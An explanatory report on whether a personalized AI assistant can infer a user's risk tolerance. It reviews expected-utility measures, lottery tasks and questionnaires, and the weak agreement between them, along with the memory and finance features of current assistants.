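# Can a personalized assistant reliably infer a user's risk tolerance?

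## What is risk tolerance, and how would an assistant come to know it?

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to accept for a possible gain. Economists and psychologists, who also call it risk attitude or risk preference, study it to help explain why people in similar circumstances make different choices about investments, jobs, drugs or dangerous sports. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now remember earlier conversations and, with the user's permission, read personal data like bank transactions or email. An assistant could use this information to estimate its user's risk tolerance and tailor its advice to fit.

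Suppose a 52-year-old woman asks the same assistant three questions in one month. She asks whether to move the $80,000 in her savings account into a stock fund. She asks whether to accept a surgeon's offer to operate on her knee, which usually restores full movement but occasionally leaves the joint worse, or to choose physiotherapy, which offers a smaller but safer improvement. She would also like to walk a mountain ridge alone in October, and asks whether she should.

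The assistant can look up past investment returns, surgical complication rates and the weather on the ridge, but these facts don't determine what the user should do. If the assistant thinks she is cautious, it might suggest moving a quarter of her savings, trying physiotherapy first and finding a companion for the walk. If it thinks she is bold, it might suggest moving most of the money, having the operation and walking the ridge alone with a satellite beacon. Either set of advice could be sound for somebody, and the assistant chooses between them using an estimate of her risk tolerance that she may never have seen.

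### Tolerance, capacity and perception

People easily confuse risk tolerance with risk capacity and risk perception. Risk capacity is how much loss a person's circumstances allow her to bear, regardless of her willingness. Risk perception is how likely and how bad she thinks the possible outcomes are.

Suppose the woman asks to put all $80,000 into stocks. She likes a gamble, so her tolerance is high. She also needs the money in eighteen months to buy out her brother's share of their mother's house, so her capacity is low. And she believes a broad stock fund never loses more than a tenth of its value in a year, but in 2008 broad US funds lost more than a third. Her perception of the risk is too low, which may explain much of her enthusiasm.

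The right response depends on which of these explains the request. If she holds a mistaken belief, the assistant should give her the correct information, and she may then change her mind. The deadline on the house limits how much risk she can safely take, however much she wants to take. Her tolerance is the only one of these that the assistant can't judge better than she can. If the assistant treats a request based on a mistaken belief as a sign of high tolerance, it will defer to a factual error.

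Some questionnaires try to measure people's beliefs about risk separately from their willingness to take it. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, an IZA World of Labor review of the methods in use, describes one called the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT. Respondents rate how risky they think it is to do something, such as bet a day's income at the horse races, and then rate how likely they are to do it.

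Psychologists and economists also use the term differently. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, point out that psychologists usually mean being willing to do things that are rewarding but could end in loss or harm. Economists more often mean being willing to choose options whose results vary more, whether among gains or among losses. A worker who swaps a certain $1,000 bonus for an even chance of $500 or $2,000 takes a risk in the economist's sense, even though she gains money either way. The economist's meaning suits the question about savings, while the psychologist's is closer to what worries people about a knee operation or an exposed ridge.

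### Expected utility and the coefficient γ

Economists put a number on risk tolerance by way of expected utility, an idea that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Each outcome *w* has a utility *u(w)*, which stands for how much the person values it. To value a gamble, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

Expected utility = p₁·u(w₁) + p₂·u(w₂) + …

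A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest total. Risk aversion comes from the shape of *u*. If an extra dollar matters less the more one already has, then losing $25,000 takes away more utility than gaining $25,000 adds, so a sure $75,000 is better than an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000.

How much better depends on how fast the value of extra money falls. The standard formula, which economists call constant relative risk aversion, has one adjustable number, the risk-aversion coefficient γ (gamma):

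u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1, and u(w) = ln w when γ = 1

When γ = 0, each extra dollar is worth the same to the person, so they care only about the average payoff. Higher values mean more risk aversion, and negative values mean the person seeks risk.

The even chance of ending with $50,000 or $100,000 shows how the number works. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to u(w) = −1/w. The expected utility of the gamble is then half of −1/50,000 plus half of −1/100,000, which comes to −0.000015. The sure amount with that same utility is 1/0.000015, or about $66,700. The same steps give the sure amounts for other values of γ:

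| γ | Sure amount judged as good as the gamble | Shortfall from the $75,000 average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $70,700 | $4,300 |
| 2 | $66,700 | $8,300 |
| 5 | $58,600 | $16,400 |

A person with γ = 2 should choose this gamble over a sure $65,000, while a person with γ = 5 should take the $65,000. An adviser who mistakes one for the other will recommend the wrong option.

"Constant relative" means that the answers scale with the stakes. At γ = 2, an even chance of $5,000 or $10,000 is worth about $6,670, the same fraction of the average as before. This makes it convenient to apply one value of γ to accounts of every size, but the scaling is an assumption that may not hold for a given person.

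Risk perception enters the formula through the probabilities, because a person weighs outcomes by how likely she believes they are. Risk capacity enters mostly through the outcomes, meaning what she would have left to live on after a loss. Only γ represents tolerance. Anyone who infers γ from a choice therefore has to get her beliefs and finances right first, because a mistake about either will make the estimate of γ wrong.

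### Three families of measure

Researchers have devised dozens of ways to measure risk tolerance. Mata and colleagues cite a division into three families.

Researchers compute behavioral measures from people's choices in a standard task. In an example from IZA World of Labor, a person chooses between an even chance of $100 or nothing and an even chance of $70 or $20. The first gamble pays $50 on average and the second pays $45, so anyone who picks the second gives up $5 on average for a narrower spread. A single choice only puts a bound on γ. Picking the safer gamble implies a γ above roughly 0.16, if one counts the prize money alone. The widely used Holt–Laury task narrows the range by presenting ten pairs of lotteries, varying the chance of the larger prize from pair to pair, and counting how often the person takes the safer one. Other tasks have people divide a sum between cash and a risky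 investment, or pump up a balloon that earns more with every puff until it bursts.

The usual argument for such tasks is that experimenters pay out real money, so misreporting one's preferences has a cost. But many participants find the tasks confusing. In one version, people name the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket, and their answers routinely make them look risk-seeking. IZA World of Labor suggests that people name a high price out of habit, as if they were opening a negotiation.

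The formula can also give implausible results when the stakes are small. Suppose the person choosing between those two gambles already has $50,000, and *w* stands for everything she owns. Picking the safer gamble would then imply a γ of about 270. Someone with that γ would value the earlier gamble, an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000, at barely more than $50,100, which is hard to believe of anyone. So a γ from a laboratory lottery means little unless we know what the researchers counted as wealth.

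Propensity measures are self-ratings of willingness to take risks, either in general or in one area of life. The best-known item comes from a long-running German household survey, in which people place themselves on a scale from 0 (avoids risks) to 10 (enjoys taking them). Other items name a specific activity. Mata and colleagues quote one about how likely the respondent would be to go white-water rafting at high water in spring. Such questions are easy to ask, and nearly everyone understands them. But respondents gain or lose nothing by their answers, and a 6 out of 10 does not translate into any particular γ.

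Frequency measures are people's reports of how often they do risky things, such as how many cigarettes they smoke a day or how often they drove above the speed limit in the past month. These reports are appealing because they concern real behavior, but they also depend on habit and opportunity, since someone without a car never speeds.

All three families are supposed to measure the same thing, yet they often give different answers about the same person.

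### What makes a measure good

Reliability, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variance in people's scores that is not random error. Suppose answers on the 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points across the population, and ρ is 0.75. Random error then makes up a quarter of the variance, so its standard deviation is 1 point. Someone who answers 5 today could easily have answered 4 or 6 with no change in attitude. In a study of ten thousand people, such errors largely cancel out in the averages, but an assistant advising one person must work with whatever error is in that person's score.

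The retest correlation compares the same people's scores on the same measure at two times to show whether they keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a group became 2 points more cautious after a market crash, the retest correlation could still be perfect, but advice based on the old scores would now be too bold for all of them. Mata and colleagues make the same point with intelligence, where people's rank order holds for decades even though a night without sleep lowers anyone's performance.

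A low retest correlation can mean that people changed or that the measure is noisy. If the random errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the observed correlation is roughly the measure's reliability multiplied by the trait's true stability. An observed 0.6 could come from a measure with a reliability of 0.6 and people who did not change, or from an error-free measure and people who changed a good deal. An assistant has reason to ask more questions now if the measure is noisy, and to ask again later if the user's risk tolerance is likely to change.

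Convergent validity is the degree to which measures meant to capture the same thing agree. Noise also limits how strongly such measures can correlate. Two measures of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.5, will correlate at only about 0.5, so modest agreement doesn't prove that they measure different things, though a correlation far below the limit set by noise suggests that they do.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts what people go on to do. Mata and colleagues wrote in 2018 that research on the later outcomes of risk preference was still largely lacking. People also sometimes take risks they would rather not take, so a score can predict their behavior and still mislead an assistant about what they are willing to accept. For example, a measure might perfectly predict the smoking of a man who wishes he didn't smoke.

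### How an assistant could find out

An assistant can ask its user directly, give her a questionnaire, look at her past choices, read accounts she has connected, or draw on conversations it remembers. A direct question or a questionnaire produces a propensity measure. Past choices and account records are closer to frequency measures, but they do not rely on the user's own report. Conversations can mix all these kinds of evidence and include remarks she made in passing about something else.

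The companies have been expanding the last two routes quickly. OpenAI reported in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. Keverenge noted in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) that by November ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all analyze a user's spending.

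OpenAI also listed what a helpful financial answer must consider: income, spending, balances, debts, goals and timing. Most of that bears on risk capacity. The list does not include willingness to take risk, although the user can bring it up. According to the feature's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can show how a portfolio divides among stocks, bonds, cash and cryptocurrency, and it keeps "financial memories" of what the user has told it. One example is a wish to keep at least a certain amount in checking. That wish could come from a cautious temperament or an irregular income, and the statement alone does not show which. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser; the law requires such advisers to fit their advice to the client's willingness to take risk.

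Claude's finance feature gives it less evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported that Claude can read balances and up to 24 months of transactions, but not investment holdings or trades. It could see that the woman has $80,000 with a broker, but not whether the money is in government bonds or a single technology stock, which is probably the most telling fact about her attitude to financial risk that any account contains. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude is also designed not to save anything to memory from a chat that has used linked accounts, or to search that chat later.

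The limits are different for health questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how US users can connect medical records and data from Apple Health, the iPhone's health app. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using either one to personalize an answer. It can form memories from conversations about health, though not directly from the connected records. In one of the company's examples, ChatGPT takes a recent injury into account when planning weekend activities. An injured knee is a very good reason for the woman to avoid the ridge, but the assistant can learn only about her capacity from it, not her willingness to take risks. Health Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that an early version in January could also connect to AllTrails for hiking ideas.

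According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not store health topics in memory unless the user turns that on. If a user mentions that she dreads anesthetics, Claude does not save the remark to memory by default, but on a paid plan she can ask Claude to search for the old chat.

General memory is broader and harder to inspect. In *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and cautions that ChatGPT does not retain every detail. A user can review and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. She can also see sources beneath some answers, but OpenAI warns that these may not show every factor that shaped a response. An impression that she is timid about money could therefore influence an answer without appearing anywhere she might think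 to look.

Google has published an example of how an assistant can infer the wrong thing from a user's behavior. Its Gemini assistant can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warned that hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son. Woodward suggests telling Gemini, "I don't like golf." That works because a wrong guess about golf soon becomes obvious, for example when Gemini suggests a golf holiday. Photographs from mountain summits could similarly mislead an assistant about a woman's appetite for danger if her husband chose the routes. That mistake would be harder to notice, because the assistant would only recommend a somewhat harder path, and she would have little reason to suspect that the recommendation was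 based on a guess about her character.

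## Do lotteries, questionnaires and real behavior agree about the same person?

When researchers give many measures of risk tolerance to the same people, self-ratings agree moderately with one another, lotteries agree rather poorly with one another, and lotteries hardly agree with self-ratings at all. An assistant therefore can't treat the measures as interchangeable. A user who keeps her savings in cash might still call herself a risk-taker or accept a gamble in a laboratory. Better measurement would remove some of the causes of this disagreement but not others.

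### From a switching point to a value of γ

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) had people choose between two lotteries in each of ten rows. The safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both have the same chance of paying their larger prize, and that chance rises by ten percentage points from one row to the next.

| Row | Chance of the larger prize | Average payoff, safe lottery | Average payoff, risky lottery | γ if the person first takes the risky lottery here |
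|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | below −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
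| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | above 1.37 |

In row 1 the risky lottery nearly always pays a dime, so only someone who loves risk would take it. The safe lottery pays more on average through row 4 and the risky one does from row 5 onward, so a person who cares only about the average payoff switches at row 5. A risk-averse person switches later. In row 10 both payoffs are certain, and the choice is between $2.00 and $3.85.

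For a person whose γ is 0.5, the standard formula becomes u(w) = 2√w. In row 6, the safe lottery gives her an expected utility of 0.6 × 2√2.00 + 0.4 × 2√1.60, or 2.71. The risky lottery gives 0.6 × 2√3.85 + 0.4 × 2√0.10, or 2.61, so she takes the safe one. In row 7, the expected utilities are 2.74 for the safe lottery and 2.94 for the risky one, so she switches. But a person with a γ of 0.45 or 0.65 would also switch at row 7. The two lotteries in row 6 are equally good at a γ of about 0.41, and the two in row 7 at about 0.68, so the experimenter can infer from a switch at row 7 only that γ is between those numbers.

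The last range has no upper end. If we count only the prize money, a client with a γ of 2 and one with a γ of 5 would both choose the safe lottery until row 10 and get the same score, although they may need different advice.

Some people also switch back and forth between the lotteries. On their first pass through the list, 28 of 212 participants returned to the safe lottery at least once after leaving it. Holt and Laury therefore counted each person's safe choices, wherever they fell in the list. About 40% of participants made six or more. That share rose to 62% when the experimenters multiplied every prize by 20 and actually paid it, but stayed at 40% when the larger prizes were imaginary. So people's γ went up with real stakes, which the formula rules out. If an assistant asks its user to imagine a gamble with $80,000, she may answer more boldly than she would if the money were real.

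### Tasks that people learn as they go

The Holt–Laury list states every probability, but participants in the balloon task aren't told how likely a burst is. Each time a participant clicks to inflate the on-screen balloon, she earns a small sum. She can stop and bank the money whenever she likes, but if the balloon bursts first, she loses what it had earned. She has to learn the odds over a series of balloons, and researchers usually score her by her average number of pumps. The score therefore reflects her beliefs about the balloon as well as her willingness to take risks. If her first two balloons burst early, she may pump less for the rest of the session because she expects later ones to do the same.

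In another task, participants also keep going for more money, but the odds are clear. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) describes a version with 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb. The computer collects one box a second, each worth €0.50, until the participant stops it. If a collected box contains the bomb, she earns nothing. Under the standard formula, a person whose γ is below 1 should stop at 100 × (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) boxes, which is 50 when γ is 0 and 33 when γ is 0.5.

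Both tasks give an estimate of γ, so we can check whether they agree about the same person. Someone who switched at row 7 of the Holt–Laury list should collect between about 24 and 37 boxes in the other task. If she collects 55, either the formula does not describe her, she made a mistake, or she wanted more risk in one task than in the other.

### Thirty-nine measures in one day

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues ran the broadest laboratory test of this kind in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). They took 39 measures from each of 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 during a daylong session in Basel or Berlin. Twenty-two were propensity measures, including the 0–10 question, DOSPERT and several scales of impulsivity and thrill-seeking. Nine came from behavioral tasks, including the balloon task and a lottery price list. The other eight were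 frequency measures of behaviors such as drinking, smoking and gambling.

After adjusting for age, sex and study center, two propensity measures correlated at 0.20 on average, two frequency measures at 0.18, and two behavioral measures at only 0.08. Among measures of different types, propensity measures correlated at 0.13 with frequency measures and 0.06 with behavioral ones, and frequency measures correlated at 0.03 with behavioral ones.

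Here, self-ratings matched people's behavior outside the laboratory better than the paid tasks did, though neither matched it well. We would expect the opposite if real money made people's answers more truthful. Part of the self-ratings' advantage may come from the format, since people also reported their own habits, and someone who likes to present herself as daring can do so in both kinds of answer.

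Frey and colleagues also ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks within each family of measures. If the measures in a family agree, the same people rank near the top each time, and the averages spread widely. For the behavioral tasks, the spread was only slightly wider than random ranks would give, so a person's rank on one task was a poor guide to their rank on another.

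Still, the researchers used a statistical model to separate what all the measures share from what only a few share, and found a general factor of risk preference, much like the one psychologists find in intelligence tests. It explained about a fifth of the differences in scores (61% of the 31% that all the factors explained together). People's scores on it were also quite stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. The factor appeared in the self-ratings and several frequency measures, but hardly at all in the behavioral tasks. Some people therefore seem to be generally bolder or more cautious than others, but paid lotteries are a poor way to measure this.

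### Different tasks, different people

Even tasks that are more alike than the balloon and the lotteries agree only weakly. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks from which one can calculate γ: the bomb task, a Holt–Laury list, a choice among six lotteries, and a list on which each student compared one lottery with a series of sure amounts. The numbers of risky choices in any two tasks correlated at between 0.22 and 0.37.

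Correlations between tasks can mislead here, because they can be high even if everyone takes more risk in one task than in another. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore converted each student's choices into ranges of γ and counted how many of the six pairs of tasks gave overlapping ranges. A perfectly consistent student would score 6. The real students averaged 2.8, and simulated students who chose at random averaged 1.3. They also simulated students whose choice in each task was drawn independently from the real students' choices in that task, and the resulting scores were distributed much like the real ones. Knowing how a student behaved in one task therefore did little to improve a prediction of their behavior in the next, compared with knowing only how students in general behaved in it.

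Even the best-fitting γ for the whole group varied by task. It was 0.39 for the choice among six lotteries, about 0.6 for both the bomb task and the Holt–Laury list, and 0.84 for the list of sure amounts. More than a quarter of the students counted as risk-seeking in at least one task and risk-averse in another.

An earlier six-task study by Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave this disagreement its usual name, the risk elicitation puzzle. Holzmeister and Stefan report that people's choices in that study varied substantially across tasks even after Pedroni's team accounted for measurement error and skill with numbers. Prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give small probabilities too much weight, did not explain the inconsistency, because participants did not stick to it or to expected utility from one task to the next. An assistant that used a more sophisticated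 formula therefore could not be sure that its user would follow that formula in the next decision.

### The largest comparison

Laboratory studies tend to use students or young adults. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues instead used long-running surveys that took two or more measures from the same people. Their analysis of agreement covered 49 samples with 460,333 respondents and 356 measures, from which they calculated 65,432 correlations.

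The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between propensity measures, 0.21 between frequency measures, 0.20 between behavioral measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures from different families. Correlations for single pairs ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, and tended to be higher when both measures concerned the same area of life.

These figures are higher within each family than those from Basel and Berlin. One likely reason is that large surveys often ask several similar questions in a row with the same response scale, while Frey and colleagues included scales of impulsivity and gambling attitudes, which are less closely related to risk tolerance. They also removed the effects of age and sex, which increase agreement between measures because young men tend to score high on many of them. But the two studies found very similar gaps between families, despite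 using very different people and methods.

### How much of the disagreement is random error?

A noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything, so measurement error is an obvious possible explanation for weak correlations between methods. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed a correction that uses repeated measurement. If a person answers two versions of the same question, the random errors in her two answers are unrelated. Whatever the answers have in common is therefore free of those errors, and the correction uses that common part to estimate how strongly two different measures would correlate without error. Among 819 Caltech students, the corrected correlations between four lottery-type methods were substantially higher than the raw ones.

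Bagaïni and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that poor reliability was not the main reason for the lack of agreement. When they examined why some pairs of measures agree better than others, reliability accounted for less than 1% of the differences. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2%, and whether they came from the same family of measures accounted for 7.5%.

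The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bagaïni's analysis shows which pairs of measures agree better than others, but not how well they would all agree without random error. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives a rough estimate. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated average reliabilities of 0.61 for propensity measures and 0.25 for behavioral ones. For the Basel–Berlin data, the six-month retest correlations of 0.68 and 0.46 can be used as reliabilities. Any real change in the participants would lower these correlations, so the corrected figures in the last column are, if anything, too high.

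| Pair of measures | Bagaïni and colleagues, observed | Corrected for error | Frey and colleagues, observed | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Two behavioral measures | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| One of each | about 0.1 | about 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The middle row is surprising because error could explain most of the disagreement among behavioral measures in the surveys, but explains little of it in Basel and Berlin. The choice of tasks probably explains the difference. The surveys' behavioral measures mostly concerned investment, gambling and insurance, and Gillen's methods also resembled one another, whereas Frey and colleagues included tasks involving balloons, cards and traffic. Their model did find one factor shared by several lottery tasks, which is consistent with the idea that lotteries measure something in common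 once measurement error is removed.

But the bottom row stays low in both studies. Frey and colleagues also corrected the correlations pair by pair, and the gap between the behavioral tasks and the other two families remained. They warned that dividing by a very low reliability can greatly inflate a correlation, so the 0.80 is not trustworthy. Asking a user to choose among more lotteries would therefore give a better estimate of how she chooses among lotteries, but it would do much less to show whether she thinks of herself as bold or acts boldly in her life.

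### Did people understand the tasks?

In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) suspected that respondents were confused. They surveyed 1,601 members of a Dutch construction industry pension fund, nearly all men, with an average age of 59. The members first chose one of four pensions that varied in risk, then made a series of five choices between a riskier pension and a safer one. Finally, they divided €10,000 between a payment in one year and a larger payment five or ten years after that.

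The median γ was 3.11 by the first method, 5.55 by the second and 0.23 by the third. At these values, the gamble between $50,000 and $100,000 is worth a sure $62,900, $57,700 and $74,000 respectively. An adviser could therefore recommend taking a sure $65,000 instead of the gamble based on either of the first two methods, but not based on the third. The first two methods ranked people similarly, with a correlation of 0.46, but neither was correlated with the third.

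Goossens and colleagues then simulated members with a fixed γ and let a share of them answer at random. When half of the answers were random, the simulation reproduced the instability they had seen, and they suggest that many members were confused or did not know what they preferred. That is possible, but the match only shows that random answers could produce the pattern. A simpler explanation for the third method's odd results is that members could reasonably have seen no risk in the question, because both payments were certain. Economists can still calculate γ from such choices if they assume that the same curve governs how people spread money over time and how they feel about gambles.

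Holzmeister and Stefan looked for confusion more directly. They tested their students' skill with numbers and asked them to estimate the average payoff and the chances of high and low earnings in each task. Neither score was meaningfully related to how consistent a student was. The students also rated how risky each of their choices had been, and each student tended to rate a choice as riskier when it implied a lower γ. So they seem to have knowingly taken more risk in some tasks than in others. However, these were university students with an average age of 23, and confusion may well play a larger part among older people who face unfamiliar questions about pensions.

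### Do the measures concern the same thing?

When people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, they seem to think about their own lives. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany for this rating and then asked what had come to mind. About 2,500 wrote enough for the researchers to sort their answers by topic. Across two open questions, they mentioned investments 771 times, relationships 760 times, traffic 645 times, careers 612 times and gambling only 119 times. People wrote about moving house, having surgery, cycling in traffic and founding a company, and tended to choose voluntary events with clear consequences.

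Very little on that list resembles a lottery for a few dollars. A lottery also involves one new decision, while a self-rating draws on many past ones, which reduces the effect of chance in any single choice. This is probably much of the reason self-ratings are more consistent. But a self-rating therefore also depends on how the person interprets her past. Of those who described a risk, more than half clearly wrote about risks they had taken, and only 2% about risks they had avoided. When the researchers asked some respondents whether their risks in the past year had been worth it, 68% said yes and only 9% clearly said no.

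Arslan and colleagues had other people read the same texts and guess each writer's self-rating. The average guess correlated with the real rating at 0.27, and readers agreed with one another more closely than with the writers. Readers can therefore form a similar impression of someone from a short account of her risks, but the account leaves out much of what goes into her self-rating. A reader often has to guess, for example, whether she took a job abroad gladly or because she had no other offer.

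Frequency measures depend on opportunity as well as risk tolerance, and Bagaïni and colleagues point out that for alcohol or cigarettes they may also reflect addiction. Someone who has smoked for thirty years may no longer be choosing to smoke in any ordinary sense.

*Mapping the Ecology of Risk* (Frey and Fischer, 2025) compared self-ratings with a much wider range of real decisions. Frey and Fischer collected thousands of risky choices from the Swiss public, such as whether to quit a job, buy a house or have surgery. They reduced these to 100 and added 62 that researchers commonly study. Another 933 people then rated their general willingness to take risks. For each of the 162 choices, they also said whether they usually took the risky option or, if they had never faced the choice, whether they would.

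A self-rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of choosing the risky option by 1.13. If an average person would take a given risk 50 times out of 100, someone who rated themselves that much bolder would take it about 53 times. Having faced the choice before multiplied the odds by 12. This larger effect partly reflects who faces which choices, since people who never consider starting a company rarely have to decide whether to start one. Even so, it suggests that circumstances can matter much more than temperament in a single decision. Temperament's small effect adds up over many decisions, so a self-rating may be a fair guide to how many risks the woman with the $80,000 will take in ten years, but it is a poor guide to whether she would want to accept the knee operation.

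Results are also somewhat mixed on whether people's choices in paid lotteries match their behavior outside the laboratory, possibly because of measurement error (Schneider and Sutter, 2026, *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*).

### Preferences formed while answering

All of these explanations depend on people already having a preference that the measures capture imperfectly. Some psychologists doubt this and think people often work out what they want when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, two tasks that look equivalent to an economist can lead the same person to different preferences, neither of which is a mistake.

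Several findings fit this view. People tend to look risk-seeking when they name selling prices for lotteries, but in an experiment that Holt and Laury cite, they looked risk-averse when they named buying prices. The students in Holzmeister and Stefan's study knowingly took different levels of risk in different tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed γ that each task measures with error. Frey and colleagues suggest that behavioral tasks, with their varied formats and instructions, prompt people to form a preference on the spot, while self-ratings draw on memories that stay much the same from one questionnaire to the next.

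But people can't be making up every preference afresh. If they were, the self-ratings would not share a general factor, let alone one that extends to smoking and drinking. The evidence fits best with a modest general disposition that the details of a decision can easily override. A lottery would therefore show the assistant mainly how the woman handles lotteries, and repeating it, however many times, would not reveal her attitude to surgery.

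### What a correlation of 0.1 or 0.4 means for one user

Suppose an assistant uses one measure to sort its users into three equal groups, cautious, average and bold, and later sorts them again with a second measure. The table shows where the second measure places the users whom the first placed in the bold group, assuming scores on both measures follow a bell curve. Some rows do not add to 100% because of rounding.

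| Correlation between the measures | Bold again | Average | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no relation) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 (typical at best for a lottery and a self-rating) | 37% | 33% | 29% |
| 0.4 (typical for two self-ratings in surveys) | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| 0.8 (for comparison) | 72% | 25% | 3% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the first label barely helps predict the second. If a user chose boldly among lotteries, the chance that a questionnaire would label her cautious is 29%, compared with 33% if the assistant knew nothing about her. At 0.4, the first label is more informative, but half of the users it calls bold are not labeled bold on the second measure, and nearly one in five is labeled cautious.

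This comparison somewhat understates the first measure's accuracy, because the second has errors too. Suppose two self-ratings are equally accurate and correlate only because both reflect risk tolerance. A correlation of 0.4 between them then implies that each correlates with the person's actual tolerance at √0.4, or about 0.63. Of the users labeled bold on the basis of one such rating, 62% would be in the bold third, 29% would be average and 9% would be cautious. If the ratings also agree for other reasons, such as some people ticking high numbers on every scale, fewer than 62% of the bold labels would be right.

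## Does tolerance for one kind of risk predict tolerance for another?

People who take more risk than their peers in one area of life tend to take somewhat more in others, but the link between investing and risks to the body ranges from moderate to almost nothing, depending on how researchers measure it. Suppose the woman with $80,000 in savings has spent several evenings discussing stock funds with her assistant, which now rates her as bold with money. When she then asks about the knee operation and the ridge, the assistant may give that rating only a little weight.

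### Separate scores for separate areas

A 1960s questionnaire combined answers to twelve dilemmas, such as whether a man with heart disease should have a dangerous operation, into a single score for risk attitude. The score was a poor predictor of the risks people took. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, argued that this was partly because the questionnaire mixed different areas of life, and designed the first version of DOSPERT to measure them separately.

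Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how likely they are to do each of 40 things. The items cover investing, gambling, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Examples from the development of the scale include putting a tenth of one's income into a very speculative stock, never wearing a seatbelt, camping in the wild, cheating on an exam and asking the boss for a raise. Each area gets its own score. Among 357 students at Ohio State University, the investing and gambling scores were related to the others as follows:

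| Other area | Correlation with investing | Correlation with gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Recreation | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Health and safety | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Social life | 0.02 | −0.15 |

Investing and gambling correlated at only 0.33. An assistant could therefore infer more about how a student treated his health from his bets on horses than from his purchases of speculative stocks.

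Random error can't explain why attitudes to investing and health risks are almost uncorrelated. On an earlier version of the scale, people's financial scores had a correlation of just 0.44 with their scores a month later. Even if the investing score were that noisy, correcting for error would raise its correlation with health from 0.04 to only about 0.07. The same correction would raise its correlation with recreation from 0.25 to about 0.4, so a better measure of attitudes to investing might predict attitudes to climbing better than the table suggests. However, half of these students were 18 or younger, and few had probably had much experience of investing.

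The health score also doesn't cover medical care, which is what the woman is asking about. *DOSPERT+M*, a later survey of medical risk attitudes in the United States, points out that the health items cover only preventive behaviors. Someone who always wears a seatbelt may still want the operation, perhaps because she sees both as ways of looking after her body. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, shortened the questionnaire and adapted it to a wider range of ages and cultures. Weber's *DOSPERT Scale* page no longer recommends the 2002 version.

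### Different tolerance, or different beliefs?

A person might invest boldly and avoid mountains because she tolerates one kind of risk better than the other. She might also simply believe that stocks are safe and mountains are not, or expect to get nothing out of a mountain. To separate these explanations, Weber and colleagues asked students to rate the risk and the benefit of each activity as well as their likelihood of doing it. They then fitted this equation to each student's answers:

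Likelihood = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

Here *b* is the student's attitude to perceived risk. A negative *b* means that the riskier something seems to the student, the less likely he or she is to do it.

For recreation, the average weights were 0.38 for expected benefit (*a*) and −0.16 for perceived risk (*b*), with a constant of 2.31 (*c*). Suppose two people both rate the risk of a ridge walk 4 out of 5, but one rates its benefit 5 and the other 2. The equation gives likelihoods of 3.57 and 2.43, a gap of 1.14 points. If they agreed about the benefit and differed by three points on the risk, the gap would be 0.48. So whether the woman walks the ridge may depend more on how much she expects to enjoy it than on how dangerous she thinks it is. For the financial items, perceived risk had the larger weight.

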